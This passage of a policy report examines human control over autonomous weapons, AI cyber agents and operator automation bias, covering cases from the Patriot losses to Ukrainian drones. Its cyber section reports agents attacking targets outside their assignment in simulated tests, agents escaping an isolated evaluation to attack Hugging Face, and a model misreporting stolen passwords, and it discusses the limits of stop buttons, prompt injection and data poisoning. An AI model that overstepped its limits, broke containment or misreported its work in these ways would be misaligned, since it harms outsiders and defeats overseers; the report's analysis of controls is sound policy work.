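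US policy reflects the same reasoning. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles locally against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, but not to select people as targets. The 2023 version exempts such weapons from senior review only if they target equipment, and adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated how much time different threats leave for each step. It modelled human decisions for a low-stress attack, AI assistance for moderate stress and full automation for high stress. The simulation can't show exactly when a person becomes too slow, because the project left the timing of human decisions in air defence to later work.

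Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, selects targets automatically by detecting radar transmissions, then flies to the source and destroys it. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person chooses where to send it and the drone finds the radar. An operator often could not choose the individual radar in advance, because a radar that is switched off emits no signal to detect. If an air-defence crew transmits for 90 seconds and then drives off, a drone already overhead can attack within that time, while a strike ordered after a report to headquarters would probably hit an empty field.

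The range of targets is also narrow. An air-defence radar emits a recognisable signal, and few civilian objects emit anything similar, so software can identify it much more easily than it can identify lorries in camera images. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar. If the crew parks beside a clinic, a weapon that responds only to the signal will still attack.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

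On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals like those the battery emits.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, explains the error. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot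 battery could send the encrypted identification signal but lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little effort on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

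According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight groups of contributory factors. Its list is more useful for preventing another loss, because transponders will sometimes fail, and tighter criteria or a working link to headquarters might have saved this aircraft even though its transponder had failed.

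After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. As Hawley describes it, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a crew returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. Returning a launcher to ready had become the step that handed control of firing to the system, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it in the rush.

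The two losses therefore had different causes. According to the British account, those who shot down the Tornado decided to fire because they believed a wrong classification. Nobody meant to fire the missile that hit the F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

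Hawley's explanation begins long before 2003. Early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army's first guidance was not to use it. In 1991, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the result and began to rely on that mode, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 did not change this. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision while the computer ran the battle.

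In early 2004 the Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked for a review. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. He told Hawley's organisation that the crews' work was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

Training received much of the blame. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that the Army's inquiries criticised an emphasis on rote drills over judgment. Crews learned facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but had little practice in interpreting a confusing picture and deciding what to do. The paper proposes realistic scenarios, feedback after each one and enough time to become expert. It also reports that automation often increases the need for training, because operators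 must know how the system should behave to notice when it is wrong. Hawley concludes, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, blames the malfunction on a disconnect between Army users and software contractors while Patriot was in development. It argues that better organisation and culture in the Army could not have prevented it. This explanation fits the broad missile criteria better than the order to the launchers, because the battery did what automatic mode was supposed to do once a launcher was ready. Still, contractors who knew how crews worked might have built a display that warned the officer. Better training would probably have helped with both losses, but it would not have changed the criteria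 in the computer.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Attack drones in Ukraine can use software for a much smaller part of the job. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone by its video feed, finds a truck and marks it on the screen. The software stores that part of the picture, looks for the closest match near the last position in each new frame, and steers to keep the match in the centre. It can keep steering after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 used the same method. According to Just Security, their operators mostly flew them manually and gave up control only for the final dive.

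The longer the software has to track a target without the pilot, the more likely it is to switch to a similar object nearby. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second, its camera takes 30 frames a second, and the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each frame. If the pilot hands over control 400 metres from the target, the software has to track it for 20 seconds, or 600 frames. The chance that it never switches is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. From 100 metres, it has to track the target for only 150 frames, and the chance rises to 86 per cent. Pilots therefore do better to hand over late, but a jammer near the target may force them to do it early.

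A person has still chosen the target, so the Pentagon would call this drone semi-autonomous. If the tracker switches from the truck to a passing bus, the drone kills people nobody selected, but it does so by mistake while carrying out a human choice. The definition covers what the weapon is intended to attack and doesn't guarantee what it hits. The 2012 directive also prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting a new target after losing its communications link.

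### Operation Spiderweb, the Kargu-2 and the V2U

The best-known use of such software was Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the pilot's signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with their own computer vision. The Pentagon lists ranking targets that a person has selected as a semi-autonomous function, so this account doesn't describe weapons that select targets on their own. It also doesn't give the number of drones that finished their attack without a pilot.

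It is unclear whether the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, has selected and attacked targets on its own. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use against supply convoys and retreating troops in Libya's civil war, without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out strike missions from start to finish.

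A drone can lack a data link in its last seconds because jamming cut the link during terminal guidance, or because somebody sent the drone to search an area by itself. The wreckage and any video of the impact could look the same in both cases. The Libyan case therefore supports a suspicion that the Kargu-2 selected its own targets, but does not prove it. A log from the drone showing when the target was marked, and whether a person or the software marked it, would be much better evidence.

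Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Just Security says it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that weapons select their own targets, but the claim comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has a motive to make Russian weapons sound alarming. Ukraine is also well placed to examine the ones that crash. Parts and software from a crashed V2U could show that it was able to pick a target, but they would be weaker evidence of how often Russian crews let it do so or how many of its choices were right.

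### How a setting or a policy moves the handover point

A weapon may be able to do more than its users allow. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another through the company's Lattice software. Just Security says that the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But the company's chief executive described a human in the loop in a 2023 interview, saying that once the drone identifies a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort.

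An Altius that could attack alone but always waits for approval seems to fit the US definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because the first covers what a weapon can do and the second covers what people intend it to do. Just Security resolves this overlap by treating the decision to let a weapon act alone as part of what makes it autonomous.

Users have practical reasons to keep the approval step. Software can react badly to surroundings its designers didn't foresee, an enemy can hack it, and it can attack the wrong target. In the United States, a weapon that isn't intended to operate autonomously in any mode also avoids the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. A force that buys the more capable drone can require approval at first and reconsider later.

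Reconsidering might take little work. An engineer could change an instruction in a drone's software from "wait for approval" to "wait 60 seconds, then attack", which would move the drone from level 5 to level 6 without changing how it looks. Patriot crews could make a similar change with one switch. Hawley and colleagues describe switching from semi-automatic to automatic as handing control to the computer, and the operator can take it back. The F-18 was lost because a second control, the launchers' status, also determined who made the final decision to fire.

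A policy can move the handover point for a whole force. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

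A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes later practice. But the Pentagon has not published the doctrine, and it is unclear which decisions count as "critical". Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also found no official statement ruling this out.

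### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders wrote that they plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They also wrote that its mission had official approval. As of early December 2026, the command was still a plan.

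It is unclear how much of the plan needs a new law. Vincent writes that creating a unified combatant command requires a statute. A legal note in the National Law Review says that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. The memo says that if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities.

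Despite the command's name, its stated mission is mainly to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. A drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target is uncrewed but not autonomous, so creating the command wouldn't by itself change who selects targets. Large numbers could add pressure to change that, because if each pilot can fly only one drone at a time, 1,000 drones in the air need 1,000 pilots, and a force short of pilots has a reason to let software do more of the work. According to the National Law Review, the Army's guidance of 1 October already calls for "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, but the publication's note doesn't specify whether a person or the weapon would select the targets.

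## Can humans stay in control of cyber operations that run at machine speed?

The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, although software can carry out an entire cyber operation, from the first scan to the final effect. People can't approve each step when a program takes several a second, but they can decide beforehand what the program is for, which computers it may touch and when it must stop. These limits work much better for defending one's own network than for attacking someone else's, and they work only if the program can't get around them.

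### Defence and attack, stage by stage

The US military runs and defends its own network and attacks those of others. Almost 440 organisations with about 61,000 military and civilian personnel do this work, according to GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025). Both defence and attack go through the four stages.

| Stage | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect unusual logins, files or traffic | Learn which computers and programs the target network contains |
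| Analysing it | Diagnose the cause and how far an intruder has got | Find a weakness and judge what it would open up |
| Choosing an action | Decide which computers to isolate, and when | Decide on a way in, the next move and the effect |
| Carrying it out | Isolate the computers and repair them | Gain access, move through the network, cause the effect |

Suppose a computer in an air base's supply office starts sending files to an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. A monitoring program detects the traffic, and an analyst or another program works out whether the cause is an intruder or a new backup system. If it is an intruder, somebody must decide whether to isolate the computer at once or watch it for an hour to learn what the intruder wants. Software then cuts the connection, and the repair begins.

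An attacker repeats the stages many times in one operation. Each computer the attacker takes over reveals more of the network, so there is more information to collect and another choice of where to go next. A single approval at the start therefore covers many choices that nobody could have described at the time.

Defenders have the stronger case for automation because the intruder sets the pace. Suppose a malicious program doubles the number of infected computers every minute. If a person needs ten minutes to read the alert and respond, the program will have infected 1,024 computers by then. If software isolates the first computer within ten seconds, the infection probably stops there, and an analyst can review the decision in the morning and reconnect the computer. This arrangement corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale.

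### Why isolating one's own computer is easier to delegate

Isolating a computer by mistake usually does little harm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *C* the harm of isolating a healthy computer and *L* the harm of leaving an intruder on it. If isolation prevents all the harm an intruder would do, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). For the supply office, *L* might be 99 times *C*, so software should isolate the computer whenever the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. For a computer that controls an air-defence radar, *C* might equal *L*, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. The network's owner can set both thresholds in advance.

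The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. We can't tell from that figure alone how many healthy computers an automatic response would cut off. An intruder who understands the response could also make a radar's computers look infected so that the software disconnects them. One precaution is to let the software isolate up to, say, 20 office computers without human approval, but none that control a radar.

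A network's owner has the authority to disconnect its computers, usually keeps a record of what they do, and often has backups. An attacker has to guess at much of what the owner knows about the network. Planners can estimate a bomb's blast from its weight and the buildings around it, but a malicious program's reach depends on which computers run the vulnerable software and what they connect to. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and a White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.

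Some cyber effects can be reversed, unlike the damage from an explosion. A force that blocks a railway's signalling computers can unblock them an hour later. But it can't undo a collision that happened during that hour, and it may not know enough about the railway to predict one.

Defenders also may not know who is attacking, because intruders often work through computers they have already taken over. If one of these belongs to a hospital, blocking its traffic stops the intrusion whoever is behind it. An automatic counterattack would disable the hospital's computer and might leave the intruder untouched. Defenders therefore need to identify the attacker before they retaliate, but not before they block traffic.

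The argument from speed is also weaker for attacks. An attack may take effect in seconds, but finding a way in can take weeks, and the attacker usually picks the moment. Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate that his personnel had integrated cyber effects with the American operation in Venezuela. When a cyber attack has to fit the timing of other forces, people plan the schedule in advance and can review the choice of target before the attack begins. They have less time if the weakness they plan to exploit is about to disappear, or if they want to disable a server that is currently attacking them.

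### What AI agents have done so far

AI agents are now used outside the laboratory, and the research agenda *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) describes them as planning and executing complex tasks in both defence and attack. The best public results cover different stages, so they don't provide a single measure of ability.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested automated software repair. Organisers for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planted flaws in widely used software, and seven teams' systems had to find and fix them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average. These are combined results, so a force that bought only one of the systems should expect it to find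 and patch fewer flaws. The systems also worked on source code with no opponent interfering. Still, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, expects agents that find and patch flaws without human oversight to become more standard, according to Defense One.

Attacking a whole network is harder because one failed step can end the attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May the newest models were ahead of the Institute's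 earlier trend.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Small gains in the reliability of each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing all 32. If each step succeeds independently 96.3 per cent of the time, the agent finishes in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 72 per cent if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The simulated network had no defenders who could respond and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results apply best to small, badly protected networks.

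In November 2025 Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. According to Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. They approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take.

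The operators were therefore in the loop at those points but not for most of the steps in between. They had no obvious legal reason to keep those approvals, so they presumably found them useful. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results. Outsiders can't easily verify the share of work done by the AI because the figure comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic has an interest in showing both that its model is capable and that the company can catch misuse.

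More recent cases involve less skilled attackers and more elaborate use of agents. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026, mainly exploiting weak or stolen passwords. In June, investigators found a group using several agents to test malicious programs against security products. GAO also notes that experts have no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so claims about different systems are hard to compare.

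### When an agent goes beyond its assigned targets

A commander who can't approve every step may approve a list of targets and let the agent work within it. This assumes the agent stays within the list. In September 2026 the UK Institute published tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed such unrequested attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs.

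At those rates, the chance of at least one such attack in ten independent runs would be 97 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol. The test doesn't establish how often this would happen in a real operation, with different instructions and targets. It is still relevant to armed forces, even though it was run without OpenAI's safeguards. Those safeguards exist to block cyber attacks, so a force that wanted to attack with the model would probably need a version without them.

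The result suggests that an instruction such as "attack only these five servers" is too weak a limit on the agent. A firewall outside the agent's control can block all other addresses, even if the agent tries to reach them. But a firewall may not contain a supply-chain attack. If one of the five servers distributes software updates, the agent could alter an update without contacting any forbidden address, and thousands of outside computers would then download it. The limit therefore has to cover what the agent may change on a permitted server as well as where it may send traffic.

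Technical barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The attack is stronger evidence about barriers than the simulation because it happened on the real internet, although it occurred during a laboratory's evaluation, not a military operation.

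A supervisor with a stop button gives limited protection. If an agent takes two actions a second and the supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem and react, the agent will take 120 more actions before it is stopped. The stop button works better with a rate limit, or with a barrier that pauses the agent before certain actions, such as changing software that other computers will install. Defenders can apply all three measures more easily than attackers because they control the network on which their agent runs, while an attacking agent has to enter a network that its own side doesn't control and only partly understands.

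### Cyber Command's agents and the approval of attacks

American policy favours rapid adoption of AI. *When AI runs the operations* (Kraprayoon and Ee) reports that the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI for both network defence and "disruption". In testimony to Congress, Sutton (2026) argued that those who adopt AI first will have an advantage even over those who follow quickly. Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, received its first dedicated funding for AI in 2026. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command is using the money to try out commercial models and to let operators switch between them. Switching makes supervision harder, because test results for one model are a poor guide to the next. Sol and Astra, for example, came from the same company, but their results in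 the Institute's test differed almost fivefold.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a review of military uses of AI, including agents, covers one of Cyber Command's projects. According to a summary of the review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, Cyber Command is building the system with Johns Hopkins University, and its AI agents combine data from various sources in one interface based on a large language model. The summary describes acquiring and analysing information, and doesn't mention any power to attack. Even so, an officer planning an attack might rely on the interface to learn which computers a target network contains, and an omission there could affect the choice of target. Supervision may also be uncertain after such tools enter service. Three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously, according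 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

More is public about a separate effort at Army Cyber Command, the Army's cyber headquarters. A task force set up in April 2026 trains AI agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer, and lets them practise in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's network. It has now planned a whole cyber protection team of agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command uses agents to run, defend and attack networks. He added that all of the work currently has a human in the loop and that people check the agents' work daily. A daily check is useful for retraining an agent but comes too late to stop a harmful action, so people also have to approve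 risky steps before agents take them.

Eubank wants to loosen the limits gradually as the agents prove themselves, and said that none had strayed so far. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how agents with more freedom would behave, because the present ones may do very little. The Army will soon face a harder decision in cyber defence. Under Project Griffin, it plans to buy agents that respond to threats so that a "human operator doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly", as Pugh put it. The Vanguard USA reports that the Army hasn't settled which responses it will allow, and will start with its own part of the network. In August, Eubank had said that people bear all the responsibility for risk and that the command had not let any agent assume it, according to DefenseScoop.

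Approval of an offensive operation starts much higher up, with the president, who can authorise one or delegate that authority under National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a 2018 order whose details are secret. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Commanders carry out the operation within those authorities. US law also requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, so Congress normally learns of an attack after it has happened.

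These requirements identify who may approve an operation, but the public record doesn't show how much detail that person must see, or whether an AI agent may choose the steps. A useful approval would specify the intended effect, the permitted systems, an expiry time and what the agent must do if it finds something unexpected. Suppose the president authorises Cyber Command to disable an air-defence network for two hours, and the agent discovers that the network shares a power controller with a clinic. Continuing would comply with the literal order, but the president had no reason to consider the clinic when giving it. The agent should refer the decision back to a person, and there is usually time for that because the attacker can postpone the attack.

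GAO lists a similar policy option, requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that AI initiates in cybersecurity. Another option is to restrict autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until someone has certified it. Both would need a definition of "consequential", which would probably include isolating a radar but not an office computer.

### Approving a sound recommendation built on false data

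An intruder can also control a military decision by changing the data that people and software rely on. In the earlier scoring example, vehicle A was more likely to be a missile launcher but stood near a house with six civilians, while vehicle B had none nearby. The software subtracts 5 points for each expected civilian death, so A scores 90 − 30 = 60, B scores 70, and the software recommends B. If an intruder changes the number of civilians near A from six to zero, A scores 90 and the software recommends A instead. An officer can check that A looks like a launcher and that the arithmetic is right, and still approve an attack that kills six people.

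Intruders can do similar damage at earlier and later points. In the acquiring stage, they can delete a sighting or alter its position or time. In the analysis stage, they can tamper with the training examples so that a detector misses a certain vehicle or mistakes one kind for another. They can also plant text in a report so that a language model treats it as an instruction, for example to leave out warnings about a site. In the choosing stage, they can change a target's value or a weapon's hit probability. Each later stage may then work as designed, which makes the error harder to notice than a crash.

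The same problem affects cyber defence. An intruder who deletes login records from one computer and adds suspicious ones to another can lead an agent to isolate the healthy computer. The agent's explanation may match the altered records, so an analyst who reads only the explanation will probably agree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely, but even a careful analyst needs another source of evidence to find the mistake.

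Military systems that hold many kinds of data together are attractive targets. The US Air Force's Cloud One uses four commercial cloud providers to host applications for command and control, logistics and personnel records. *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) reported on the aftermath of an intrusion. Many intruders only copy data, but after any breach the defenders must check that the records are still correct. Commanders may then have to choose between waiting and using data they no longer fully trust.

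Digital signatures offer partial protection. A sensor or an operator attaches a code to each record, and any later change makes the code invalid. A signature on the original record would expose the altered number of civilians. Signatures would not expose a false sighting that an intruder entered through a stolen account, because the signature would be valid. They also would not have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, which no enemy had altered. A fresh image from a separate system could reveal all three errors, provided that system doesn't get its information from the original one.

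Armed forces also need a way to keep working once they suspect their data has been altered. GAO suggests keeping a fallback for critical cybersecurity functions, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, for when an AI system fails. Targeting staff could similarly go back to original images and paper maps. The fallback needs its own copy of the data from before the intrusion, because a manual procedure that starts from the altered record will lead to the same wrong target.

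## How well do people supervise these systems?

A person who approves or monitors a machine's output is a safeguard only if they notice its errors. In experiments, people often miss errors, and they also reject correct output. How often they make each mistake depends on the task, the time available and how reliable the machine has been so far, so no single figure describes how well people supervise.

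### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as attacking a timber lorry because software called it a missile launcher, and errors of omission, such as missing a real launcher because the software raised no alarm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from over-reliance rather than the technology itself. This argument is more convincing for decision-support systems than for a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch.

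Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is known to be more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. On their account, the ship's combat system identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, instead blame a complicated display. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing, and mistook its civilian identification signal for a military one. If the display was to blame, the crew misread the system rather than distrusted it, and a clearer display would have helped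 more than greater trust.

Rates of automation bias (approving wrong recommendations) and algorithm aversion (refusing correct ones) are meaningful only together, because an officer could avoid the first mistake by refusing every recommendation and the second by approving every one.

### Why people stop checking

People learn to trust a machine that is usually right. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 100 cases and a careful five-minute check always finds the error, an analyst will spend on average 500 minutes, more than a working day, for each error found. An analyst who only skims the output will finish much earlier and still be right 99 times out of 100.

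People are also less aware of what is happening when they monitor a system than when they do the work themselves. A pilot who steers a drone knows its height from having set it, while a supervisor has to check it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

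Operators' attention is also limited, even when machines do most of the work. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles that they could redirect in flight. Performance and awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, at both a slow and a fast pace, even though the operators gave only high-level instructions. Air traffic studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The limit probably depends on the task, so these results don't establish 15 as a safe number for drones.

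People take shortcuts under time pressure. In a study that Cummings and colleagues cite, researchers gave participants the best possible rule for scheduling tasks, but under enough time pressure the participants couldn't apply it and used much worse rules of their own.

Software can also narrow the options before a person has thought about the problem. Commercial pilots in a 1994 experiment accepted computer-generated flight plans that were significantly worse than the alternatives. Cummings found a similar effect when a decision aid recommended a single way to redirect missiles to new targets. Showing people everything can also cause problems. Military users who compared two displays for assigning missiles said the detailed one created too much work, while the one that filtered the options left out details they needed to understand the problem.

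### The nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether reliance on AI depends on how much people know about it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were representative, but those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

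Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the first five test rounds, they had 10 seconds to answer and could see part of every distinguishing feature. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and one feature was completely hidden.

In most rounds, people gave a first answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, people received no advice and their first answer stood.

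Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with the most to judge it best. They measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The curve has the expected shape, but the differences are small. The average score was only 0.23 and nobody scored above 0.86, so the estimate for the top is based on few people.

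The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The paper's appendix more usefully compares changes that corrected a wrong answer with changes that spoiled a right one. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of helpful changes rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps.

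People changed their answers most often when their adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. But when the adviser was described as still in testing, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They recruited the cadets by emailing all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offering a tiny course bonus for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

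| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

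The analysis of errors uses only the easier rounds, because people could not check the advice when a feature was completely hidden. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap.

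Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The young members of the public responded much the same to every adviser.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of training, because nobody assigned training at random. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI tools, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They scored higher on AI background, but that score did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge they can't prove it. Giving the relevant course to a randomly chosen half of a cadet class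 before the test would be a direct way to find out.

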